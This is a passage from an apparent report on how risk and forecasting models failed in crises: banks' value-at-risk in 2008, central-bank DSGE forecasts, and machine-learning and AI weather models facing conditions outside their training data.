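O'Brien and Szerszen also asked whether a better model had been available. For each bank they built a rival VaR from nothing more than the bank's own daily trading results, using a standard method called GARCH. It forecasts the next day's variance as

σ²(next day) = b₀ + b₁ × σ²(today) + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

where the surprise is the difference between the day's result and its forecast. The constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from two years of past results. A large surprise raises the next day's VaR immediately.

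The GARCH model also had too many exceptions in the crisis, with rates between 2.4 and 3.4 percent. It did far better than the two worst banks' own models, lowering the exception rate from 10 to about 3 percent at one bank and from 5 to about 2 percent at the other. At the other three banks the average rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.2 percent, and at one of them the bank's own model was more accurate. The GARCH model spread exceptions out more consistently than it reduced their number. The banks' own VaR changed over months while their profits and losses changed over days, partly because their data windows averaged about three years and they typically updated their market data with a lag of about a month.

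More sophisticated VaR models did little better. *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* argues that a model specialised in extreme losses would have protected banks' portfolios, but when O'Brien and Szerszen applied that kind of method to the five banks, the exception rate was still between 1.9 and 4.4 percent. No version could predict a sudden jump. One bank's largest loss exceeded its VaR by more than 26 times its usual daily swing, and the GARCH model missed it by the same distance. A GARCH model built on a bank's total results also can't identify which positions are dangerous, so it could be used to check the bank's model but not replace it.

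The slowness of the banks' models may even have benefited the financial system. In the earlier example of 20 banks holding the same bonds, a rise in estimated risk forced all of them to sell at once. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together because they were all adjusting slowly, and they doubted that such gradual changes could produce strong feedback. A VaR that adjusted faster would have been more accurate for each bank but more likely to make the banks sell at once.

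### What the better-prepared firms did

The Senior Supervisors Group sent eleven firms a questionnaire and interviewed their senior managers in November 2007. Firms that had avoided large losses used several risk measures with different assumptions, including the size of their positions before any offsetting, and changed the assumptions as markets changed. They had valued complex securities themselves instead of accepting credit ratings. Some sold a small part of a holding to find out what price it would fetch. Managers at some firms raised concerns about mortgages with their senior colleagues in the summer of 2006, when reducing the risk was still cheap.

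The firms with the largest losses tended to accept the output of one main system without challenging it. They kept super-senior tranches at or near full value even as the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Some treated a bond plus insurance against its default as having zero risk because they assumed the two prices would keep moving together. Information also wasn't shared within firms, so one business kept buying loans while managers in another knew that lending standards were slipping.

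These contrasts are plausible but not strong evidence. The supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged each firm's practices, which makes it easy to see good practice in the firms that did well. They also did not name the firms, and their review stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis, so readers can't check whether the firms that looked well run then were still doing well a year later.

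Goldman's risk chief described how the firm came to reduce its mortgage exposure in an interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2010), which investigated the crisis for the US Congress. By December 2006, Goldman's mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row. Its daily VaR at 95 percent had averaged roughly $12 million. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting, where participants concluded that the mortgage market had become volatile in a way it had not been before and decided to reduce the firm's exposure to it.

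Jorion, following a newspaper account, says that the mortgage desk's losses exceeded the VaR for several days in a row, but the interview notes mention only the losing streak. If each loss was smaller than the VaR, a backtest would have recorded no breaches, and the managers acted on the streak itself. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten losing days in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries, and the odds were even lower for this desk because it normally made money. Checking for such streaks is a simple test that needs no model of prices, but it works only if the firm marks its holdings down promptly.

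Good risk management only partly explains Goldman's results. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, the firm went well beyond cutting its risk and bet on a fall in mortgage securities, with net short positions that peaked at about $10 billion in February 2007 and $13.9 billion in June. This bet was a new risk that happened to pay off. Goldman's managers had noticed the trouble in mortgages, but eight months later the firm's hedge fund reported 25-standard-deviation moves.

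### Did VaR fail, or did people misuse it?

VaR's defenders correctly say that it was never an estimate of the worst possible loss. Jorion points out that losses should exceed it regularly, and that even when risk is measured perfectly, large losses can follow from bad luck or a deliberate choice to take risk. The S&P 500 lost 38 percent in 2008, less than the 43 percent it lost in 1931, so a portfolio of shares could lose heavily without any fault in the model. Most firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that their VaR had performed as expected.

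A VaR estimate implies how often losses will exceed it, which anyone can check. UBS's losses exceeded its 99 percent VaR 29 times in one year. If its model had been accurate, the chance of 29 or more such exceptions would have been less than one in a billion billion. O'Brien and Szerszen studied five banks' models during the crisis, and losses exceeded VaR more often than the models implied at all five.

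Over the whole period from the early 2000s, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1 percent, so the models could be called accurate on average. But almost all of those exceptions fell in the crisis, so the average hid the failure, as it did in the earlier example of the model that was badly wrong on five days a year.

The case that institutions misused VaR is strongest where they applied it to questions it could not answer. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital at the end of 2007, at a confidence level of 99.98 percent over one year. This figure estimated, to five significant digits, a loss that should happen once in 5,000 years. Jorion thinks it was uncertain by several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG used a similar calculation to maintain that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed, and later required a $170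 billion bailout.

The use of borrowed history from Aaa bonds is harder to classify as model failure or misuse. A bank can't compute VaR without choosing data for every position, so the choice is part of the model, and checking whether the model works includes examining that choice. A defender would still call it misuse, since the formula had nothing to do with it. Both explanations are partly true. The model failed because its warning came late and was too weak, and people misused it by treating a small VaR as permission to hold enormous positions.

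### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

In 2009, regulators adopted interim measures known as Basel II.5 to deal with VaR's weaknesses in periods of stress, according to IFLR's *PRIMER* on market risk. The measures included stressed VaR, which a bank calculates for its current portfolio using price data from a year of severe losses. If the $100 million portfolio would have had a daily volatility of 3 percent in such a year, its stressed VaR is $6.99 million. Banks hold capital against both ordinary and stressed VaR, so the requirement no longer shrinks as far in calm times. But the bad year still has to come from the past, and a product invented since then has no prices from that year. The bank has to use a proxy, which is how the Aaa mistake happened.

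VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall does, by averaging the losses in the worst cases. Two portfolios could each have a 99 percent VaR of $2.4 million, but on the worst 1 percent of days one loses about $3 million and the other about $50 million. Those amounts are their expected shortfalls at 99 percent.

Under the reforms due to replace VaR in the capital rules, banks would use expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5 percent of days. If losses follow a bell curve, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99 percent VaR of 2.33. The two measures differ noticeably only when the tails are fatter than a bell curve's.

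Expected shortfall averages the worst losses, but the worst 2.5 percent of 250 days is about six days of data. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall for their five banks were reasonable before the crisis, but during it the average loss on exception days was 20 to 80 percent larger than estimated. Delays in implementing the reforms have also kept VaR in use longer than regulators planned.

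### VaR since the repairs

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that banks' VaR became too cautious again after the crisis. Inflation and the war in Ukraine later ended a long quiet period in markets. Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* counted between 10 and 30 exceptions a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023 among about three dozen banks that report in the United States, where the count had previously stayed at seven or below. Three dozen accurate models at 99 percent should produce about 22 exceptions a quarter between them. By that standard the models were roughly right in 2022 and much too cautious before, although the article presents the rise as a sign that they were stretched. The exceptions were somewhat concentrated, with 14 banks accounting for all 30 in the second quarter of 2022. Interest rates rose over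 many months that year, which probably gave the models' data windows time to catch up.

The market fell much more abruptly in April 2025. After the US government announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by almost 5 percent on one day and about 6 percent on the next. Someone who held $100 million of those shares with a VaR of $2.4 million would have had exceptions on both days, with each loss at least twice the VaR. Banks hedge their positions and often earn more from trading when markets are volatile, so their results could have been quite different.

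Under historical simulation, the VaR can also drop suddenly when old losses leave the window, even if the portfolio has not changed. In the earlier example, the three worst losses in the window were $4.1 million, $3 million and $2.4 million. Once the two larger losses of April 2025 enter, the $4.1 million loss becomes the third-worst, and the VaR jumps to that amount. It stays at least that high until the $4.1 million loss is 250 trading days old and leaves the window. The third-worst loss may then be much smaller, so the VaR can drop overnight. It can drop again around the start of April 2026, when the two April 2025 losses leave the window.

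That date fell in 2026, the year of the Hormuz shock to oil supplies, which Risk.net reported had forced dealers to rethink risk. Stressed VaR does not have this quirk, because its window stays on the chosen bad year. But a bank that had chosen 2008 would have been preparing for a collapse in oil demand, and the problem in 2026 was supply.

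## Macroeconomic models in the 2008 crisis

While banks used value-at-risk to estimate the next day's losses, central banks used macroeconomic models to forecast growth, unemployment and inflation two or three years ahead. Central banks have to look that far ahead because interest rate changes take a long time to affect prices and jobs. In 2008 their forecasts missed the deepest US recession since the 1930s.

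### What a central bank's model does

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations describing how households, firms and policymakers respond to one another. Staff supply the latest data, a path for the central bank's interest rate, and assumptions about whatever the model doesn't explain, such as world oil prices. The equations then give paths for output and inflation.

A toy version needs only two equations, with everything in percent:

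growth this year = 2 − 0.5 × (interest rate − 4)

inflation next year = inflation this year + 0.5 × (growth this year − 2)

Suppose inflation is 3 percent and the central bank wants 2 percent. If it leaves the interest rate at 4 percent, growth stays at 2 percent and inflation at 3 percent. If it raises the rate to 6 percent for two years, growth falls to 1 percent and inflation falls to 2.5 percent, then to 2 percent.

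The two coefficients of 0.5 come from past data. If banks suddenly stop lending, growth might drop to −3 percent with the interest rate still at 4 percent, and neither equation has a term that could account for the drop.

Real models have dozens or hundreds of equations, and forecasters adjust the results. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, later reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), points out that no central bank relies entirely on models and that human judgement sometimes dominates the forecast.

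### The standard model before the crisis

By 2008 many central banks used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because households and firms plan ahead, stochastic because those plans allow for random events, and general equilibrium because everyone's choices must fit together. The benchmark was a model of the US economy by the economists Frank Smets and Raf Wouters. In it, households decide how much to work, spend and save, firms set prices they can change only occasionally, and the central bank sets an interest rate.

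Economists built models from individual choices largely because of the Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas. Suppose unemployment was 5 percent in years when inflation was 2 percent, and 4 percent in years when inflation unexpectedly reached 4 percent. A policymaker might conclude that permanent inflation of 4 percent would keep unemployment at 4 percent. But unemployment fell in those years because wages had not caught up with prices. Once workers expect 4 percent inflation, they ask for higher pay and unemployment returns to 5 percent, so the old relationship disappears because the policymaker tried to use it. A DSGE model is meant to avoid this by starting from things that policy shouldn't alter, such as how people value leisure, and working out how behaviour would change under a new policy.

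In the Smets–Wouters model, households own the machines and buildings and rent them to firms, so no firm needs a bank loan and no bank can fail. A collapse in lending could enter only as an unexplained shock to spending or investment, which the model would forecast to fade as earlier shocks had. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) describes how the model is fitted to seven data series and driven by seven such shocks. Of the 36 parameters estimated from the data, 17 describe the shocks. The model also had no lower limit on interest rates, and during the crisis it forecast deeply negative rates, a stimulus that the Federal Reserve could not provide.

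### What forecasters expected in 2008

The table shows the central range of Federal Reserve policymakers' projections for 2009, from the June 2008, October 2008 and June 2009 editions of the *Summary of Economic Projections*.

| Date of projection | Growth in 2009 | Unemployment at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 2.0 to 2.8 percent | 5.3 to 5.8 percent |
| October 2008 | −0.2 to 1.1 percent | 7.1 to 7.6 percent |
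| June 2009 | −1.5 to −1.0 percent | 9.8 to 10.1 percent |
| Outcome | −0.2 percent | about 10 percent |

The policymakers moved in the right direction but were late, and by June 2009 they were too pessimistic about growth. The Federal Reserve's staff did no better in June 2008, when they forecast growth of 1.0 percent for 2008 and 2.4 percent for 2009. Later estimates were −2.8 and −0.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession, Accessible Data* (2015). According to a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Economists in policy roles bad at forecasting* (2014), there were 62 recessions around the world in 2008 and 2009, and forecasters had predicted none of them as the previous year was ending.

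The most candid account came from the New York Fed, where Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, compared the staff's forecasts with the errors forecasters typically made between 1986 and 2006. In October 2007 the staff forecast growth of 2.6 percent for 2008. Based on those past errors, growth had about a 70 percent chance of falling between 1.3 and 3.9 percent. It was −3.3 percent by the estimate available in 2011, 5.9 points below the forecast. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was wrong by 4.4 points, or more than six million people, when an error within 0.7 points was normal.

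If forecast errors followed a bell curve, the unemployment error would have been a six-standard-deviation event. Potter called the bell-curve assumption erroneous. The figure also has the same weakness as Goldman's 25 standard deviations, because forecasters had measured the usual error in a calm period. Economists call the two decades before the crisis the Great Moderation because growth and inflation were unusually steady.

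The staff assigned probabilities to worse outcomes, but until the autumn of 2008 they put the chance of a recession as deep as the one already under way at no more than 15 percent. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the New York Fed, pointed out that share prices had fallen as far as they had in countries that went through depressions. Taking that into account raised the estimated chance of such a recession to about 50 percent.

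Potter listed several causes. The staff played down the risk of a large fall in house prices because their research had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued. A more cautious approach would have been to take the risk seriously on much weaker evidence. The staff had also paid little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient. They saw from mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible but didn't connect it to jobs and output until 2008. Potter thought complacency after two stable decades was the biggest failure.

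Forecasters also lacked accurate data on current output. The first official estimates showed only a mild fall in 2008, and statisticians took three years to revise the figure to −3.3 percent. A forecaster who checked a model against the latest data at the end of 2008 would have greatly underestimated its error.

### A good record from quiet years

Before the crisis, DSGE models had seemed to forecast well. Edge and Gürkaynak repeated the usual test for 1992 to 2006, using only the data available on each forecast date and re-estimating the model each time. They compared its forecasts with those of a purely statistical model and with the Greenbook, the forecast the Federal Reserve's staff prepared for policymakers. The DSGE model generally had the smallest errors, except for inflation in the very near future.

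They then asked how good the best of these forecasts was. They fitted the equation

actual value = α + β × forecast + error

for each method. A good forecast has α near 0, β near 1, and errors that are small compared with the movements it is trying to predict. For inflation about a year ahead, the DSGE model's β was 0.2, and its forecasts explained 2 percent of the variation. For growth they explained 8 percent. The other two methods were about as bad. If the model forecast inflation of 2 percent six quarters ahead, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 0.2 to 3.8.

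A constant forecast equal to the average of the whole period did about as well as any of the three methods, and often better. The comparison is a little unfair because no forecaster could have known that average in advance. A forecast that repeated the latest figure usually did worse than the DSGE model.

Edge and Gürkaynak don't treat the DSGE model's poor forecasts as proof that the model was wrong. If a central bank sees inflation coming and raises interest rates enough to stop it, the remaining changes in inflation are surprises, and even a perfect model would forecast no better than a constant. A bad model wouldn't either, so fifteen quiet years gave policymakers almost no evidence about which model to trust. The DSGE model had also been built to explain those years, so even a test on data held back from the model was less independent than it looked.

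When Edge and Gürkaynak extended the test to the crisis, all the forecasts missed the recession and then its severity. The Blue Chip consensus, a survey of about 50 business forecasters, improved as each quarter approached because the forecasters could use monthly figures and the news, which the models couldn't.

### What credit spreads added

Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide tested how much of the failure came from leaving out finance. They added data on the credit spread to the Smets–Wouters model, along with equations that link borrowing costs to investment. The credit spread is the difference between the interest rate on medium-grade corporate bonds and the rate on ten-year US government bonds. It widens when investors fear that firms will default.

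In July 2008, the standard model and the Blue Chip forecasters both predicted a weak year followed by a rebound in 2009. The versions with credit spreads forecast no strong rebound. They still didn't predict the collapse in late 2008, but they gave bad outcomes enough weight that it fell only just outside their 90 percent forecast range.

By January 2009 the difference was larger. Official output figures stopped at September 2008, only two weeks after Lehman failed, so the standard model forecast a recovery. A version with spreads up to September didn't forecast a recovery, but it had too little data from after the failure to predict the plunge. It matched the Blue Chip forecast for the fourth quarter only once it included the spreads for October to December.

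The quarter had already ended by then, so this result shows that financial prices can reveal a recession before official statistics do, not that they can predict one. The economists also chose the addition after the crisis, when they knew which information had mattered, but the theory behind it was older and spreads were public throughout. One reason for the neglect is that models with financial frictions forecast better mainly in periods of financial distress, as Del Negro and Hasegawa found. An institution that chose its model by average accuracy before 2008 therefore had little reason to pick one of these.

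### Structural breaks

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon think the problem goes deeper than a missing financial sector. In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, they separate ordinary randomness, such as tossing a fair coin, from a structural break, such as someone swapping the coin. The most damaging breaks change an average. If quarterly growth has averaged 0.6 percent and the average falls to −1 percent, a model fitted to the old data keeps forecasting a return to 0.6, so its forecasts are about 1.6 points too high every quarter.

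Hendry and Mizon object to DSGE models in particular because of how they treat expectations. In these models, what people spend today depends on what they expect to earn tomorrow, which depends on what they will then expect for the day after. The models link these steps with the law of iterated expectations, which states that your best guess today of what you will expect tomorrow is whatever you expect now. The rule works for a fair coin, since you expect a 50 percent chance of heads on both days. If someone swaps in a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, today's expectation was wrong and the rule fails. People in the real economy notice such changes and alter their plans, while the people in the model carry on as if they knew the true odds. Hendry and Mizon compare this failure to a fire station that burns down whenever a fire breaks out.

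They also show why a break is hard to diagnose. Using artificial data, they produced almost identical slumps by changing quite different parts of a simple model. Anyone watching the first bad quarters could see that something had changed, but not which equation to repair.

A modeller writing at longandvariable replied that some DSGE models already allow parameters and volatility to change, which is a fair correction to the claim that the whole approach assumes a fixed world. But these models learn how parameters change from the changes in their data, so they could still miss a new kind of break. The criticism of DSGE models also doesn't show that a different type of model would have forecast 2008 any better. The statistical model in Edge and Gürkaynak's test lacked the DSGE models' theory of expectations, and it missed the recession too.

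### Were forecasts the wrong test?

Many modellers answer that nobody can forecast a crisis, and that forecasting isn't the main purpose of these models. Edge and Gürkaynak argue that a DSGE model is mainly for working out what would happen under a different policy, and for giving policymakers a consistent account of how the economy moves from one state to another. A model could be useless at predicting next year's inflation and still be right about how a rate rise would affect it.

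This defence is strong on timing, and hardly anyone expects a model to predict the month when a bank will fail. When the economist David Andolfatto raised this point, Potter accepted it but replied that very few economists in government agencies and large banks had predicted the depth of the recession, even when they assumed that one would happen. The models' defenders say that models are for questions such as "What happens if lending collapses?", but a model without lenders can't be used to answer that question, so the models of 2008 also fell short by their defenders' standard.

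Economists have since added banks and a lower limit on interest rates to many of these models. Edge and Gürkaynak wrote in 2010 that the real test of the new generation would be to explain the first business cycle after the models were built. That cycle included a pandemic and then a jump in energy prices when Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank of England rebuilt the way its main model, COMPASS, handles energy after prices had jumped, much as others had added finance to their models after 2008.

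### Judgement was already in the forecasts

The forecasts that missed the recession already contained a great deal of human judgement, so it doesn't follow that central banks needed more. The Greenbook was a judgemental forecast, the policymakers submitted their own projections, and the New York Fed's staff used many sources besides models.

On the day after Lehman failed, Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, told her colleagues that her directors had become much more pessimistic and that falling employment and financial stress might feed on each other (quoted in City A.M., *What Fed chair Yellen was saying the day after Lehman went bust*). Even so, she described her growth forecast as "similar to the Greenbook's", with the risks skewed to the downside. Four days earlier, New York Fed staff had recommended keeping the interest rate at 2 percent and expected it to stay there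 until early 2009 (*FRBNY Blackbook*, 2008). By mid-December the Federal Reserve had cut the rate almost to zero.

Shared forecasts may have made it harder to act on private doubts. Potter noted that the New York Fed's numbers closely tracked the Blue Chip consensus, and a forecaster who stays near the consensus is unlikely to be the only one who is wrong. Officials did sometimes challenge the analysis. In June 2005, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan questioned an assumption in the research that had found house prices reasonable, but staff continued to treat a large fall as unlikely. Adding a person to the process is therefore a weak safeguard if that person starts from the model's number and has no separate evidence strong enough to change it.

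### From Stockton to Bernanke

In 2012 the Bank of England's governing body commissioned a review of the Bank's forecasting from David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve. *Forecast errors*, a 2013 Bank of England speech, quotes Stockton's conclusion that the Bank's recent forecasts had been "noticeably worse than prior to the crisis" and marginally worse than those of outsiders. The Bank had persistently predicted too much growth and too little inflation. Stockton nevertheless judged the forecasting process fundamentally sound.

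The Bank of England (2013) accepted most of the options for change. It agreed to publish alternative scenarios, to compare past forecasts more systematically with what happened, and to consider adding more detail about the financial sector to its models. It rejected two options that would have made disagreement easier to see. One was to have staff present their own forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. The Bank argued that a second forecast might confuse the public. The other was to publish individual members' forecasts.

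Eleven years later, Bernanke made several of the same recommendations after another large forecasting error. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. Bernanke found that other central banks had done about as badly and thought that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, but he severely criticized the Bank's tools. Key software was out of date, COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift fixes had left a system so unwieldy that staff struggled to run alternative scenarios.

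Two of Bernanke's findings apply to models well beyond central banks. The first is that in volatile periods, staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had too little time to maintain the models when they most needed it. Bernanke therefore wanted dedicated staff for this work. The second is that judgement can "paper over problems with the models". Suppose a model forecasts wage growth of 3 percent and staff, who expect 5 percent, add 2 percentage points by hand. If they do this every quarter, the published forecast looks sensible and nobody has to ask why the model's forecast is always too low. Bernanke recommended that staff and policymakers regularly discuss any variable whose forecast depends mostly on such adjustments.

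The Bank of England first responded to that recommendation with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The typical error in the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had risen from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Surprises in energy prices explained about half of the peak error, and other global shocks explained most of the rest. These shocks couldn't explain why the Bank kept underestimating inflation after 2022. Its staff think firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages, which would be a structural break of the kind Hendry and Mizon describe.

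No alternative beat the Bank's forecasts overall in that evaluation. Staff judgement greatly improved forecasts of current-quarter growth during the pandemic, when the models' errors were about three times as large. The Bank's forecasts for two or three years ahead were no better than the models'.

### Scenarios in place of a single forecast

Even if nobody can forecast well in a crisis, policymakers can consider how badly each decision would turn out under different assumptions. Bernanke wanted such scenarios to accompany the main forecast regularly. The toy model illustrates their use with two scenarios. In the baseline, growth one point below 2 percent lowers inflation by half a point a year, while in the alternative it lowers inflation by only a quarter of a point. In both, inflation starts at 3 percent and the central bank holds its chosen interest rate for two years.

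| Interest rate | Inflation after two years, baseline | Inflation after two years, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 7 percent | 1.5 percent | 2.25 percent |
| 8 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.0 percent |

If the committee sees only the baseline, a rate of 6 percent is the obvious choice. With both columns, it can see that 6 percent leaves inflation too high if the alternative is right, while 8 percent pushes inflation far too low if the baseline is right. The choice then depends on which mistake would do more harm, as well as which column is more likely to be right.

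The Bank of England has moved some way towards this. Its published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". It is now a projection, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline, so a member can vote on interest rates without believing the projection. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February gave about five pages to the central projection and ten to risks and sensitivities, plus an annex of policy simulations. The committee split 5–4 that month over whether to keep the interest rate at 3.75 percent.

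Not everyone welcomed the change. In a response collected in *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024), Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that guidance based on scenarios might raise the extra return that investors demand for holding UK assets.

Scenarios are only as good as the people and models that produce them. The New York Fed's briefing of 12 September 2008, three days before Lehman went bankrupt, contained alternative scenarios, but its staff still recommended no change. If a model has no lenders, someone has to guess the effects of a lending collapse and enter them by hand.

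Potter's example of a scenario that worked came from bank supervision. In 2009, US supervisors tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a recession longer and deeper than most forecasters expected. If the banks could keep lending then, such a recession became less likely. The test didn't depend on anyone forecasting the deeper recession, because the supervisors attached a capital requirement to the scenario.

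## How AI systems perform outside their training conditions

Economists fitted the benchmark macroeconomic model of 2008 to seven data series. An AI weather model learns from about four decades of global weather, and a language model from much of what people have published. Training on that much data might let a model perform well in conditions its builders never saw. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the predictive models that banks use, in AI weather models and in general-purpose language models.

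### Banks' models in the pandemic

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how Covid had affected their machine learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by experts. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, reported that about 35 percent of the banks had seen performance worsen. They blamed large economic movements, such as rising unemployment, and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too. The survey covered 26 banks with about 88 percent of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so the 35 percent is about nine banks.

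The survey recorded only whether the effect was small or large, not how much accuracy those nine banks lost. It was also probably too early to catch every failure, because the government was guaranteeing small business loans in full and letting lenders skip credit checks, and forbearance was postponing mortgage defaults. A model that predicts default could have been badly wrong that August without anyone being able to tell. Hospitals find out sooner whether a prediction was right, and one in the United States switched off its alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 2020.

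Even after this experience, half of the banks said that machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said that it had become less so. Smaller banks bought more ready-made models from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warned that such models are harder to monitor because the people who understand them work outside the bank.

Slides for the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warn that AI models may deteriorate so abruptly that a bank has little time to repair them. The warning is a reasonable inference from how the models work, but the slides give no figures for how fast or how far performance falls.

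### AI weather models against physics

Weather forecasting provides much better figures because forecasters learn the outcome within days, can measure their errors in degrees, and can compare an AI model with one based on physics. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each part will change over the next few minutes, repeating the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Those laws still hold in a storm stronger than any on record. An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and those patterns are not guaranteed to hold in such a storm.

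In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period which supplied most of the training data for the AI models. They then collected every later reading that broke one of these records, including 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone.

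Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES across all readings, and all of them forecast wind better. But HRES beat every AI model on record-breaking readings at almost every forecast range. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same events, possibly because they had all learned from the same data set.

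### Did the test favour physics?

Part of the gap came from what developers train these AI models to do. Suppose the record for a city is 38 degrees, and three days ahead there is a 30 percent chance of 40 degrees and a 70 percent chance of 34. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 34 = 35.8 degrees

which is well below the record. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore rarely forecast a record, even when it has correctly learned that one is quite likely. A single run of a physics-based model would give either 40 or 34.

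Zhang and colleagues scored the models mainly on days when a record had actually fallen, which rewards a model that forecasts records too often. They added other tests to address this problem, and HRES also did best on those. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), a follow-up that Zhang co-wrote, found that the ranking depended heavily on the scoring method. Its error rates for 2022 imply the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred.

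| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Aurora missed 73 records and raised 11 false alarms, while HRES missed 47 and raised 99. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, Aurora is better, with 84 errors against 146. If a miss does ten times as much harm, HRES is better, with a weighted total of 569 against 741. The two perform equally when a miss is about 3.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. A city that has to open cooling centres would probably consider a miss worse than that. The score on which the AI models did best in the follow-up penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which is the opposite of what most warning services would want.

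Biegert and colleagues also found that all the models contained roughly the same information about coming records and differed mainly in how often they forecast one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, a 2026 paper that statistically corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them, found that the AI models were potentially more accurate on records than the physics-based ones. But the correction uses the outcomes that the forecasts are scored against, and an institution facing a crisis has to act on the uncorrected forecast before it knows those outcomes.

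Forecasters can avoid relying on a single number by running a model about 50 times with small variations and counting how many runs break the record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI systems of this kind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every physics run, while between 9 and 21 percent were hotter than every AI run. Records happened about as often as the AI systems predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the physics-based system predicted.

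Zhang and colleagues had expected AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with unprecedented events. For heat in 2022 that expectation was wrong, at least in the sense that these systems did better than physics-based forecasts. This result covers only one year and one variable, and it depends on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 are in both. The AI systems did clearly better when judged against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed with the other. To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI systems did better again. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every run of the AI systems, though a station can be hotter than the average of the grid square around it.

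### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A local record is a mild kind of novelty. London was hotter on 19 July 2022 than on any July day between 1979 and 2017, but a model could learn how such heat develops from other places that had been that hot. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, set a harder test. They retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without the periods that contained tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, then tested it on all 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

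The model retrained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather as well as the original but failed on strong cyclones, a failure that an average score would not have revealed. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens, and a Category 5 storm in these data is below 970 hectopascals. Almost all of the original model's forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 went below 970. Every forecast from the retrained model had the hurricane weakening at first and then staying above 980, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. A control model, trained with the same amount of data removed at random but with the strong storms kept, performed about as well as the original.

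The retrained model did worst when Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data. It forecast that the storm would weaken towards the range of strengths in that data. The macroeconomic models of 2008 made a similar mistake by repeatedly forecasting a return to the old average growth rate.

The weather model could learn from similar storms in other regions. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong cyclones in the western Pacific but with those in the Atlantic, and it did much better on Pacific storms than the version that had seen no strong cyclones at all. It matched the original on three of the 13 Pacific storms. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, although many have equally low pressure, because different physical processes drive them. If this holds in finance, a model could learn about a bank run in one country from runs in others,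 but it couldn't learn about a worldwide shutdown from ordinary recessions.

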